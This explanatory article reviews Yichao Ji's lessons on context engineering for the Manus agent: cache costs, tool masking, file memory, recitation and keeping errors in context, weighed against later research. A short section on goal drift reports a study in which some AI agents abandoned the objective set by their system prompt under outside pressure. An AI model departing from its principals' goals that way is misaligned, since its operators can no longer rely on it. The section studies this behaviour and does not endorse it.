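# Ji Yichao's "Context Engineering for AI Agents": the lessons from building Manus and how they have held up

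## The post, its author and how an agent rereads its context

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) is a blog post by Yichao "Peak" Ji, co-founder and chief scientist of the company that makes Manus, an AI agent. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until a task is done. Its tools might open a web page, run a command or write a file. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each call and returns the result. The model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output: standing instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and the record of the work so far. Model companies measure and bill for that text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Context engineering means deciding what goes into an agent's context at each step, and in what form and order.

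Ji published the post on 18 July 2025, about four months after Manus launched, for other people building agents. It is a practitioner's account with a few figures and no experiment that a reader could repeat, so it is good evidence of what Manus did but weaker evidence of what would work elsewhere.

Ji had been writing software since high school, when he made Mammoth, an iPhone browser. It was briefly the most downloaded browser of its kind in China, according to Innovators Under 35, MIT Technology Review's list of young inventors. The post draws on his later experience at his startup Peak Labs, where he trained language models from scratch to extract facts from text and built a search engine called Magi on top of them. Magi launched in November 2019. OpenAI released GPT-3 about half a year later, according to Huxiu's *Manus的生存悖论* (2026), a Chinese business article on Manus. GPT-3 could pick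 up a new task from instructions and examples in its context, without retraining, and Ji writes that his own models "became irrelevant overnight".

The slow pace of the work was also a problem. In an October 2025 talk, transcribed in yuntaozhang999's *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji recalled that one round of training and evaluation took one or two weeks. His team spent those weeks working on benchmark scores before it knew whether the product had a market.

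He therefore decided not to train a model for Manus. The company uses other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, and focuses on the context it gives them. It can then ship improvements within hours, and when a supplier releases a better model, the product improves instead of becoming obsolete.

Beijing ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus in April 2026, and Manus is now independent again, as AsiaOne reported in *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

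### The loop

Suppose a user asks Manus to compare rents in three cities. The harness builds the first context from the system prompt (the standing instructions), the definitions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads this and writes an action, a short structured call that names one tool and fills in its settings, such as an address for the browser to open. The harness runs the call inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer set aside for the task, and collects an observation, in this case the text of a page of listings. It appends the action and the observation to the context, then sends the whole context to the model again, and the model writes the next action. The cycle repeats until the task is complete.

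An agent rereads its context at every step because a language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Anything that should influence step 30 has to be in the context at step 30. The context gets longer with every step, while each new action stays short.

Ji says that a typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls and that the average ratio of input tokens to output tokens is about 100 to 1. A chatbot's ratio is very different, since a one-line question can easily produce several paragraphs of answer. Ji does not explain how the company arrived at either number or how much tasks vary, but the ratio is plausible because the worked example below comes out close to it. Huxiu reports that Manus had processed more than 147 trillion tokens in its first eight months or so, up to December 2025.

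### Reading, writing and the KV-cache

A model first processes the tokens of its context in parallel and computes a set of intermediate results for each one, a stage engineers call prefill. It then generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one just before it. This second stage is called decoding.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, the current Sonnet model when Ji wrote, still appears on Anthropic's *Pricing* page at 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens. But at 100 input tokens for every output token, the input costs 20 times as much as the output if the provider charges full price for all of it. Most of an agent's bill is then for input, and most of that input is text the model has already processed.

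The KV-cache avoids this repetition. Nearly all large language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. In every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token, both of which are lists of numbers. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. A token never draws on later ones, so its keys and values stay the same whatever text follows, and the provider can store them for reuse. When a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider loads their stored keys and values and runs prefill only on the rest.

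A cache hit lowers the price of processing the input and shortens the wait before the first word of output. The model still uses every token in the context, and the context takes up the same amount of space. Ji calls the cache hit rate, the share of input tokens that come from the cache, the "single most important metric" for an agent in production. He does not give Manus's own rate.

A provider can reuse stored results only up to the first token that changes. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself and its position, but from the second layer on they also reflect every token before it. If token 500 in a context of 40,000 changes, the stored results for the first 499 tokens remain valid, but the provider has to process the other 39,501 again, even though only one of them is different. Adding text at the end leaves all the stored results valid, so an agent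 loop suits caching well as long as the harness only appends.

In the October talk, Ji gave an example of how this can surprise builders. Some systems hand part of a job to a sub-agent, along with the full history so far. If the sub-agent has its own system prompt and tools, its context differs from the main agent's almost from the beginning. The long shared history after that point then gets no discount, and "you have to pay the full price," according to yuntaozhang999's transcript.

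### What a 50-call task costs

Ji quotes mid-2025 prices for Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if the tokens come from the cache. The post doesn't calculate how this tenfold difference affects the cost of a whole task.

Take a task with 50 calls. The opening prompt, with instructions, tools and request, has 10,000 tokens. Each call adds 1,000 more, of which the model writes 300 as its action and the tool returns 700 as the observation. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 11,000, and the fiftieth 59,000. In general, with an opening prompt of P tokens, growth of g tokens per call and n calls, the total input is

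nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

which here gives 500,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,725,000 tokens. The model has written only 15,000 tokens in that time, a ratio of 115 to 1. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so long tasks become expensive quickly: 100 calls instead of 50 would mean 5,950,000 input tokens, about three and a half times as many.

Without a cache, the 1,725,000 tokens cost about 5.18 dollars. With perfect reuse, the provider charges full price for each token only the first time the model processes it. The full-price tokens are the opening 10,000 and 1,000 more on each of the 49 later calls, 59,000 in all. The provider charges the cached rate for the remaining 1,666,000, which brings the total to about 0.68 dollars.

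Both totals leave out the cost of output and any surcharge for writing to the cache. At Sonnet 4's prices, the 15,000 output tokens add about 23 cents with or without a cache. Anthropic also charges 1.25 times the normal input price for tokens that it stores for five minutes, which adds about 4 cents in the cached case. With these included, the task costs roughly 5.40 dollars without a cache and 0.95 with one. That is a saving of a little under sixfold, compared with the tenfold difference between the headline prices for cached and uncached input. The cached total also assumes perfect reuse, which is optimistic because a tool that runs for longer than five minutes can let the cache expire. Storing tokens for an hour costs twice the normal input price.

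Providers have since made cached input cheaper. In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for it. By late November 2026, it charged a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2 and a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but still a tenth on most of its older models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list also shows a rate of a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* shows the same rate for Gemini 4 Neon. The table applies each model's prices to the same 50-call task, again excluding output and surcharges.

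| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Task with no reuse | Task with perfect reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, mid-2025 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $5.18 | $0.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $13.80 | $0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $3.45 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $13.80 | $1.14 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $5.18 | $0.43 |

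The rows are only roughly comparable, because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens and a stronger model may need fewer calls. But the gap within each row is wider than when Ji wrote. At the 2025 prices, perfect reuse cut the input bill by a factor of less than eight. It now cuts the bill by a factor of about 12 on three of the newer models and 17 on Fable 5.2.

Mistakes have become relatively more expensive. If something near the start of the context changes just before the fiftieth call, the model has to process all 59,000 tokens again. That one call then costs about 18 cents instead of 2 at the 2025 Sonnet prices, and about 47 cents instead of 2 on Fable 5.2.

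Surcharges for cache writes have also become common. OpenAI charges 10 dollars per million tokens to store GPT-6.2 Astra's input for 30 minutes and 20 dollars for 12 hours, compared with a normal input price of 8 dollars. Google Cloud will begin charging 3.75 dollars per million for Gemini 4 Neon on 12 January 2027. These fees apply when the provider first stores the text, so they offset only a small part of the saving on a task where the model rereads the same text dozens of times. They matter more for short tasks that end before the model has reread the stored text much.

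Outsiders can't tell how much of this saving Manus gets. As Huxiu points out, the company doesn't publish its gross margin, so they can't work out what share of its revenue goes to model suppliers.

### The six lessons

Only the first of Ji's lessons is about the cache as such, although the price of rereading also shapes his advice on tools and files. The rest concern how a model behaves when its context grows long, repetitive or full of errors. He did not derive any of them from theory. The team rebuilt the agent's framework four times, each time after finding a better way to arrange the context, and Ji jokingly calls the process "Stochastic Graduate Descent", after stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks through many small corrections. He describes the results as "local optima", meaning solutions that beat the alternatives close by and may still fall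 short of the best one. "None of what we've shared here is universal truth," he adds at the end. In the order of the post, the lessons are:

1. Design around the KV-cache, by keeping the start of the context fixed and adding only at the end.
2. Mask tools instead of removing them: leave every tool's definition in place, and block the unsuitable ones while the model writes.
3. Use the file system as context, so that bulky material sits in files that the agent can open again when it needs them.
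4. Steer the model's attention through recitation, by having the agent keep rewriting its to-do list at the end of the context.
5. Keep failed actions and error messages in the context, where the model can take account of them.
6. Vary the wording and layout of the record, so that the model does not fall into copying its own past steps.

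## Stable prompts, a fixed set of tools and files as memory

Ji's first three lessons all concern what a harness should change during a task. Only appending to the context costs the least, but users add tools, and long tasks fill the context with old web pages and files, so builders have to decide which edits are worth the extra cost.

### Keeping the start of the context fixed

Ji says a common mistake is to put the current time, precise to the second, at the top of the system prompt so that the model can tell the user what time it is. Each request then differs from the previous one within its first few tokens, so the provider can reuse almost nothing.

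Other changes are harder to spot. A harness often stores tool calls and results as JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and many programming languages don't guarantee that the fields are always written in the same order. If a listing for a flat gives the price before the address one time and after it the next, the data is the same but the tokens differ, so the cache can't be reused from that point on. Ji therefore recommends deterministic serialization, which always turns the same data into the same text. The harness should also not change past actions and observations.

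Some providers cache automatically, while others require the builder to mark a breakpoint, the position up to which the provider should store its results. Ji advises builders to include at least the whole system prompt before the breakpoint and reminds them that caches expire. Teams that run a model on their own servers have to switch caching on and send all requests from one session to the same machine, since another machine may not hold the stored results. This is hard at scale. According to yuntaozhang999's transcript, Manus used no open-source models by October 2025 because, Ji said, the big providers' caches could make a flagship model cheaper.

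In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), Lumer, Nizar and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured the benefit of a stable prompt. They gave a web research agent questions from a benchmark of PhD-level research tasks. They tested four models with a system prompt of 10,000 tokens, running 40 sessions per model for each caching setup. In the baseline, a unique identifier at the start of the system prompt prevented caching, as a timestamp would. The other setups cached the whole context, cached only the system prompt, or tried to keep tool results out of the cache.

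With the best setup for each model, cost fell by 41 to 80%. The table compares two of the setups with the baseline. "Wait" is the time until the first output token.

| Model | Cost saved, whole context | Cost saved, system prompt only | Wait reduced, whole context | Wait reduced, system prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 81.4% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.5% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
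| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 41.4% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 45.9% | 8.8% longer | 30.9% |

The latency results are less consistent than the cost results. The abstract's range of 13 to 31% leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose best result was 6.1%. GPT-4o became slower when the provider cached everything. Lumer and colleagues suspect that writing tool results to the cache added overhead, but response times on a public service also vary with load.

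Caching the whole context saved about as much money as caching only the system prompt, and slightly less on three of the four models. Lumer and colleagues conclude that builders should cache the stable prompt and treat tool results as poor candidates for caching, since no other session will reuse them. That advice seems too broad for long tasks, where the model rereads those results dozens of times in later calls within the same session. Lumer and colleagues acknowledge that the system prompt was large compared with the history that followed it, so caching the history could save only a little more.

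The 50-call example from the previous section also starts with 10,000 tokens, but its history grows to 49,000. At the 2025 Sonnet prices, caching only the opening prompt would lower the input cost from 5.18 dollars to 3.85, while caching everything would lower it to 0.68. So the experiment is good evidence for keeping the start of the context fixed, but it doesn't establish how much an append-only history saves.

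### Blocking tools without removing them

Tool definitions usually sit near the start of the context too, just before or after the system prompt. Their number tends to grow, especially now that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides an open standard for connecting outside tools to an agent. Ji warns that if users can add their own tools, someone will add hundreds, and the model will choose the wrong one more often or take an inefficient path.

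Manus tried to remedy this by loading only the tools that suited the current step, but Ji now advises against adding or removing tools mid-task unless it is absolutely necessary. One reason is that changing the tool list invalidates the cache. At call 26 of the 50-call example, the context has 35,000 tokens, of which 34,000 would normally come from the cache. If the tool list changes, the provider has to process those 34,000 again, which adds about 9 cents to a task whose whole input costs 68 cents. On Claude Fable 5.2, it would add about 27 cents to 81 cents.

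Ji's other reason is that the history still contains calls to tools that the list no longer defines. This can lead the model to call a missing tool or write a call that doesn't fit any definition.

Manus instead keeps every definition in place and masks the unsuitable tools. Before writing each token, a model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Masking overrides the scores of forbidden tokens so that the model can't select them. A state machine, a program that tracks the task's stage, determines which tools the model may use.

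Builders can get much of the same effect by writing the first few tokens of the model's reply themselves and letting the model continue. Engineers call this response prefill, though it has nothing to do with the prefill stage in which a model processes its input. Ji describes three modes:

- **Auto:** the harness writes only the marker that opens a reply, and the model decides whether to call a tool.
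- **Required:** the harness also writes the marker that opens a tool call, so the model has to call some tool but can choose which.
- **Specified:** the harness goes on to write the beginning of the tool's name, so the model has to choose from the tools whose names begin that way.

This is why the names of Manus's browser tools all start with `browser_` and the names of its command-line tools start with `shell_`. Once the harness has written `browser_`, the model can only complete the name of a browser tool. A prefix selects only one family of tools at a time, so allowing a mix of tools from different families still requires a true mask.

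Masking doesn't shorten the tool list, and long lists take up space and confuse the model. According to yuntaozhang999's transcript of the October talk, Ji said Manus by then avoided this problem by giving the model only 10 to 20 basic functions, for jobs such as reading and writing files, running shell commands, searching and using a browser. The model reached everything else through these functions.

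Much of the rest consisted of programs already installed on the agent's virtual machine, including format converters, speech recognition and a command-line program for calling MCP tools. The system prompt named the most common ones without explaining them, and the agent could run any of them with a help option to learn how it worked. For heavier computation, the agent wrote a Python script that called software packages or outside services. Given a year of stock prices, for example, the script would analyze them and add only the result to the context.

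Manus could add a new program without changing the tool list, which kept the cache valid. This approach was somewhat less reliable, because software can force an ordinary function call to match its definition, but doing the same for free-form code is very hard. Ji said the team had tried running Manus entirely on code and settled on a mixture. He also suggested that other builders use no more than about 30 tools, but admitted that this was "just a random number in my mind."

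Some techniques in the July post no longer work on the newest models. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a prefilled reply, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for an agent-building toolkit. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject any request that forces a tool call, which rules out Ji's "required" and "specified" modes. On Claude models that do allow forced tool calls, changing the tool-choice setting mid-task discards the cached messages but not the cached tools and system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*.

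OpenAI, by contrast, has turned Ji's idea into a product feature. Its *Function calling* guide describes a setting, allowed_tools, that restricts the model to part of the tool list without changing the list, so the builder keeps the savings from caching. This may not always work smoothly. In the forum thread *Problem with tool_choice causing caching issues*, a developer asks how to change parameters of this kind without losing the entire cache.

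Both companies also offer tool search, which loads tool definitions on demand. Anthropic's version leaves deferred tools out of the starting context. When the model finds one by searching, the system appends its definition to the conversation, so everything before it stays cached. This answers both of Ji's objections, because the cache is preserved and, since tools are only added, the history doesn't fill up with calls to missing ones. Since July 2026 Anthropic has also offered a test feature for adding or removing tools mid-conversation without losing the cache. Removing a tool still leaves its old calls in the history, where the model could imitate them.

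The advice to start with few tools has held up better than the method of masking them. OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, and Anthropic's *Tool search tool* guide recommends keeping the three to five most used tools loaded and loading the rest only when needed.

### Files as memory

Observations usually take up far more room than tool definitions. A single web page or PDF can be very long. Ji notes that models tend to get worse well before the context reaches its maximum length, so many harnesses cut or summarize old material.

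Ji objects that an agent chooses each action based on everything that came before, and nobody can reliably predict which observation will matter ten steps later. Any permanent deletion may therefore remove something the agent later needs, so shortening should be restorable. The harness can drop the text of a web page if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file path. The agent's file system then works as a memory of unlimited size, which the model reads and writes as needed.

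The argument shows that permanent deletion is risky, but not how risky. Restorable shortening has risks too, because a page can change after the agent first visits it, and the agent has to realize that it should look again. Ji also speculates that state space models could make good agents if they used files as memory. These models are faster than transformers but struggle to use distant parts of a long text.

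In the October talk, Ji distinguished two ways of shortening the context, one of which, compaction, is reversible. Manus keeps a full and a compact form of every tool call and result. For example, the full form of a call that writes a file contains a path and the text to write, but once the file exists, the compact form needs only the path. Browser actions keep their address and searches keep their query, so the full form of almost every action can be recovered.

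The trigger is a context of roughly 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, even for a model that accepts a million, because that is where Ji typically sees repetition, slower responses and lower quality. yuntaozhang999's transcript gives the order of operations:

1. The harness compacts the oldest part of the history first, perhaps half of the tool calls. It leaves newer calls in full as examples, because otherwise the model may copy the compact form and write calls with missing fields.
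2. It checks how much space this has freed. After several rounds the gain becomes small, since even compact calls take up room.
3. It then turns to summarization, which replaces earlier context with a shorter account. The summary draws on the full versions of the calls, and the last few calls stay as they were so that the model knows where it left off and doesn't change its style.

Summarization loses detail, so Manus sometimes saves the entire earlier context as a log file, which the agent can search with ordinary text tools. Ji also found that giving a model a form to fill in, with fields such as the user's goal, the files it had modified and where it had stopped, worked better than asking for a free-form summary. The output is then at least stable, and the team can improve the form over time. He gave no measurements to support these claims.

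### The cost of shortening the history

Compaction conflicts with the rule against changing the history. It edits the oldest tool calls, so nearly all of the cached history comes after the edit. Ji acknowledged in the talk that reducing the context affects cache efficiency, but didn't say by how much.

Suppose that the task in the running example continues until the context reaches 128,000 tokens, at call 119, and that compacting the older half of the calls removes 40,000 of them. The opening prompt stays cached, but the provider has to process about 77,000 surviving tokens again. At the 2025 Sonnet prices, this costs an extra 21 cents. Each call is then 1.2 cents cheaper, so compaction pays for itself after about 17 calls. In general, if D tokens disappear, R previously cached tokens need processing again, and the normal and cached prices are p and q, the number of calls needed to break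 even is

(R/D) × (p/q − 1)

On Fable 5.2, where cached input costs a fortieth of the normal price, the same edit takes about 75 calls to pay for itself. Cheaper caching has made it harder to justify shortening the context to save money. Shortening can still be worthwhile if it keeps the model working well, which is Ji's reason for the trigger.

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) tested how deleting old material affects two software agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 100 tasks, each of which required fixing a real issue, such as a bug, in a public code repository. The study covered 42 ways of deleting material and 9,400 runs in all. The methods differed in whether the harness deleted reasoning, tool output or both, how much it deleted, and whether it removed whole blocks or random tokens.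 Half of them deleted material immediately, and the other half waited two turns.

When tool output was deleted after a two-turn delay, 5 of 42 evaluations showed a statistically significant fall in the number of tasks solved, compared with 19 of 42 when it was deleted immediately. But the agents often had to do extra work to keep up their scores. When the harness deleted all tool output after two turns, Trae agent solved 70 tasks, compared with about 75 normally, and its median run became 73% longer. Agents reread deleted outputs up to five times as often as outputs they still had.

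This partly supports Ji's approach, because the agents recovered much of what they had lost by reopening the files. The study also bears on his claim about ten steps. In runs without deletion, when Mini-SWE-agent reread something, it had typically last seen it six turns earlier. For Trae agent, the gap was typically 12 turns.

The financial results were worse. If every input token cost the same, deletion with a delay would have lowered the estimated cost in 26 of 42 evaluations. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, it didn't lower the cost in any of them, and in 26 the increase was statistically significant. These configurations kept rewriting the history, whereas Manus compacts in occasional batches, which should break the cache less often. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues didn't test batches, and they deleted at random, so more selective deletion might lose less and cause less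 rereading.

In *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues found a similar penalty in web research. On 100 tasks with the model GPT-OSS-120B, keeping only the latest 12 rounds of tool responses cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything. Summarizing whenever the context reached 48,000 tokens saved about 7% but lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. Their alternative leaves the text unchanged but drops the stored keys and values of old tool responses, so the model no longer draws on those responses directly and the provider doesn't have to reprocess the rest. Across three models and four benchmarks, this cost 27.7% less on average than summarization at the usual thresholds and scored 1.7 points higher. It requires control of the software that runs the model, which a company like Manus doesn't have when it rents models from a provider.

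A harness can also wait for evidence that an observation is out of date, which requires no prediction. If an agent reads a file again, for example, the new copy replaces the old one. *Contexture* (Hong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used rules of this kind to mark 64% of the tokens in recorded agent histories as candidates for removal. The system removes the marked text only when memory is short or the edit would waste no cached work. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average and fell by 3.7 in the worst case. In the same tests, replacing older tool outputs with placeholders lowered accuracy by 3 to 28 points. Most of the delayed deletions in Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues' study gave less worrying results, so the damage probably depends a good deal on the model and the task.

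Some providers now restrict these edits. According to Anthropic, a request to Fable 5.2 fails if the harness changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn. Compacting old tool calls in place, as Ji described, can trigger this error. Since September 2026, Anthropic has been testing a function that summarizes earlier messages on request and keeps recent turns word for word. The reasoning from those recent turns stays valid in some cases. Anthropic calls this compaction, but in Ji's terms it is summarization, so a builder who wants to restore the details later still has to save them elsewhere.

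## Restating goals, keeping errors and avoiding repetition

An agent with a well-managed context can still fail because it forgets its task, repeats a mistake or falls into a repetitive pattern. Ji's last three lessons address these problems. Each is a claim about how the text in a context changes a model's behavior, so researchers can test it more directly than his advice on cost.

### Moving the plan to the end of the context

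On complex tasks, Manus used to write a checklist of its planned steps in a file called todo.md. After each step, it rewrote the file and checked off what it had done. Ji calls this recitation and describes it as a deliberate way to direct the model's attention.

In recitation, the model updates the file by writing out the list in a tool call, which the harness appends to the context. At call 30 of the 50-call example, the user's request is about 29,000 tokens back. If the model has just updated its list, the remaining steps are only a few hundred tokens from where it writes its next action. Ji expected this to help because models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, and because an agent can wander off topic over dozens of calls. Recitation also leaves the cached history intact.

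The drawback is that it takes many calls. In the October 2025 talk, according to yuntaozhang999's transcript, Ji said that in March or April of that year perhaps a third of the actions in some tasks only updated the list. If 17 of the 50 calls in the running example were updates, dropping them would cut the total input from 1,725,000 tokens to 858,000. The real saving would be smaller, because an update probably adds less text than an ordinary call.

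By October, Manus had replaced the todo.md file with a separate planner agent, which the main agent calls as a tool. Ji said a second agent could review the work from a different perspective and run on a different model. He also said todo.md "still works" and can produce good results, so the reason for dropping it was its cost. The planner may preserve the file's effect, because if it returns the current plan as a tool result, the plan still arrives at the end of the context.

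A harness can also restate the plan without using any of the model's turns. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, the openJiuwen team at Huawei (2026) took up Ji's idea in a harness that lets Claude Opus 5 operate desktop programs. Before the main work starts, a read-only pass checks the files and programs named in the task and writes a briefing. Before every model call, the harness inserts this briefing after the latest observation. It removes the briefing once the model has replied, so copies don't accumulate in the history.

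On 93 tasks that each involved several applications, the full agent scored 89.5%. Without the reminders, it scored 82.9% when it was given only the latest screenshot and 84.0% when it was given all of them, losses of 6.6 and 5.5 percentage points. But the team removed four other signals along with recitation: the number of actions left, a reminder to save, a warning about looking at the screen too long without acting, and the handling of repeated failures. The full agent was also given the last three screenshots, a setting neither reduced version used, and the team ran each version only once. The results therefore don't show whether removing recitation caused most of the loss or almost none of it.

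Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested reminders on their own in a much simpler task. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger one record at a time and had to number its answers. Partway through, Serval added 10 to a number in the model's history. Without reminders, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included the last correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

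This is good evidence that a fresh reminder can override an older error. But Serval's reminder was always correct because it came from outside the model. Manus's model wrote its own list, and if it checked off a step it hadn't finished, it would keep reciting the mistake.

Some reminders did harm. The model also had to flag any record whose code had appeared before. When Serval repeated the task rules before every record, the model made a flagging error within the first 25 steps in every run. A list of the codes already seen roughly halved the rate of flagging errors, but it made the model lose count in all 20 runs, which never happened without added text. A short statement of the current position therefore seems safer to recite than a full set of instructions.

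### Goal drift in newer models

Ji wrote about the models of mid-2025, and later ones may need less help to stay on task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective, in a simulated stock-trading job. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to put the environment first. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations.

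The newer models did worse when Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal and let each continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, which involved deciding the order of patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

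Menon and colleagues' results suggest a limit to recitation, though they didn't test it. In the version with the changing goal, several models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the stocks they should no longer have held. Reminding a model of a goal it has already identified may not fix that. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently once the system prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already owned, but the other models improved little or not at all. These results are a reason to spell out in a to-do list what finishing a step involves.

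### Keeping failed actions in the context

When an action fails, many builders have the harness delete the attempt and try again. Some reset the model and rely on temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, to produce a different action. Ji recommends leaving the failure in the context. His argument has four steps:

1. Failures are a normal part of long tasks, because models make things up, tools misbehave and web pages return errors.
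2. A failed action and its error message are evidence of what doesn't work.
3. The model conditions on that evidence. Its weights stay the same during the task, but seeing the failure makes it less likely to choose a similar action.
4. If the harness erases the failure, the model is back in much the same context that produced it, and is likely to make the same mistake again.

Ji calls this one of the most effective ways to improve an agent, though he gives no figures. The third step is most open to doubt, because a failed action in the context could act as a warning or as an example to copy, and Ji's sixth lesson is that models copy what they see.

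Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed that models can imitate the errors in their context rather than learn to avoid them. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

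The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models handled a long history better, and the largest, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still self-conditioned. Thinking prevented self-conditioning, at least in the Qwen3 family, whose thinking models stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

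In this experiment, nothing in the history marked a wrong total as wrong, whereas Ji is talking about failures that the environment reports. The result is a good reason to correct or remove unmarked mistakes, but it isn't evidence against keeping error messages.

Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since deciding whether a step in such a task was wrong often takes judgment.

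Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested reported failures directly in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failures took up at least 40% of the history. This comparison can't establish that the failures caused the lower success rate, because harder tasks also lead to more failed actions and make success less likely.

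To separate the two, Wang and colleagues stopped runs partway through and continued them with different histories, keeping the state of the simulated house and the number of remaining actions the same. They added failed actions with their error messages to some histories, and the same number of neutral turns of matching length to others. In a third group, they deleted the agent's most recent failures. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history.

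| Change to the history | A quarter of the way through | Halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 failure | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Add 1 neutral turn | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Add 2 failures | −5.7 | −6.0 |
| Add 2 neutral turns | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| Add 3 failures | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Add 3 neutral turns | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| Delete 1 failure | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Delete 2 failures | +20.0 | +13.6 |

Adding failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than adding neutral turns of the same length, so their content did some harm. With two or three added turns, though, at least half of the drop came from the extra length.

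Deleting failures is closer to the choice Ji describes, because the agent really produced them. Deleting one failure helped only slightly, and the shorter context could explain much of that gain. Deleting two helped far more than the shorter context alone is likely to explain. But the second result comes from a different group of runs, each with at least two failures, and the agent may have been stuck in a loop in many of them.

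These results are the best evidence against Ji's advice, but they come from one small model and one benchmark. The model could write at most 256 tokens per turn, which left it little room to work out why an action had failed. Some of the added failures may also have involved actions it had no reason to try, in which case the error messages contained nothing useful. Wang and colleagues have only correlations for stronger models. GPT-5.1, for example, succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without errors and 33.3% of runs with errors.

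The best evidence for Ji's view comes from web agents. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that keep written notes instead of their full history. One kind rewrote its notes at every step, while the other could only add to them. Both could record that the environment had rejected an action, but the rewriting agent soon lost this information. The feedback survived in 25.6% of runs two steps after it entered the notes, and in 0.8% after five steps.

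The rewriting agent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that only added notes. It repeated the action six times or more in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the other agent. In one task on a map website, both agents tried to empty a text box with a command that didn't exist, and both wrote down the error. The rewriting agent then lost its note and kept issuing the command, while the other agent never tried it again.

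This supports the last step of Ji's argument, with some reservations. Savadikar and colleagues tested short notes, whereas Ji keeps the raw action and error message. Adding notes without rewriting them also preserved other facts, which may have helped the agent avoid some of the same situations.

The two sets of results are compatible. A clear error message is worth keeping while the agent might still try the same thing again, especially if the message points to an alternative and the model can reason before it acts. Removal makes more sense when nothing marks a mistake as a mistake, when the same failure appears several times, or when a small model has to act with little reasoning. Deleting an old failure is also more expensive than deleting the latest one, because it invalidates far more of the cache.

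The openJiuwen team's harness combines the two approaches. It leaves failures in the history, but after a desktop action fails in the same way three times, it adds advice to try something else. After six such failures, it blocks the action. A builder could also keep one short note about a failure and drop the repeats, although none of these experiments compares a note with the full error message.

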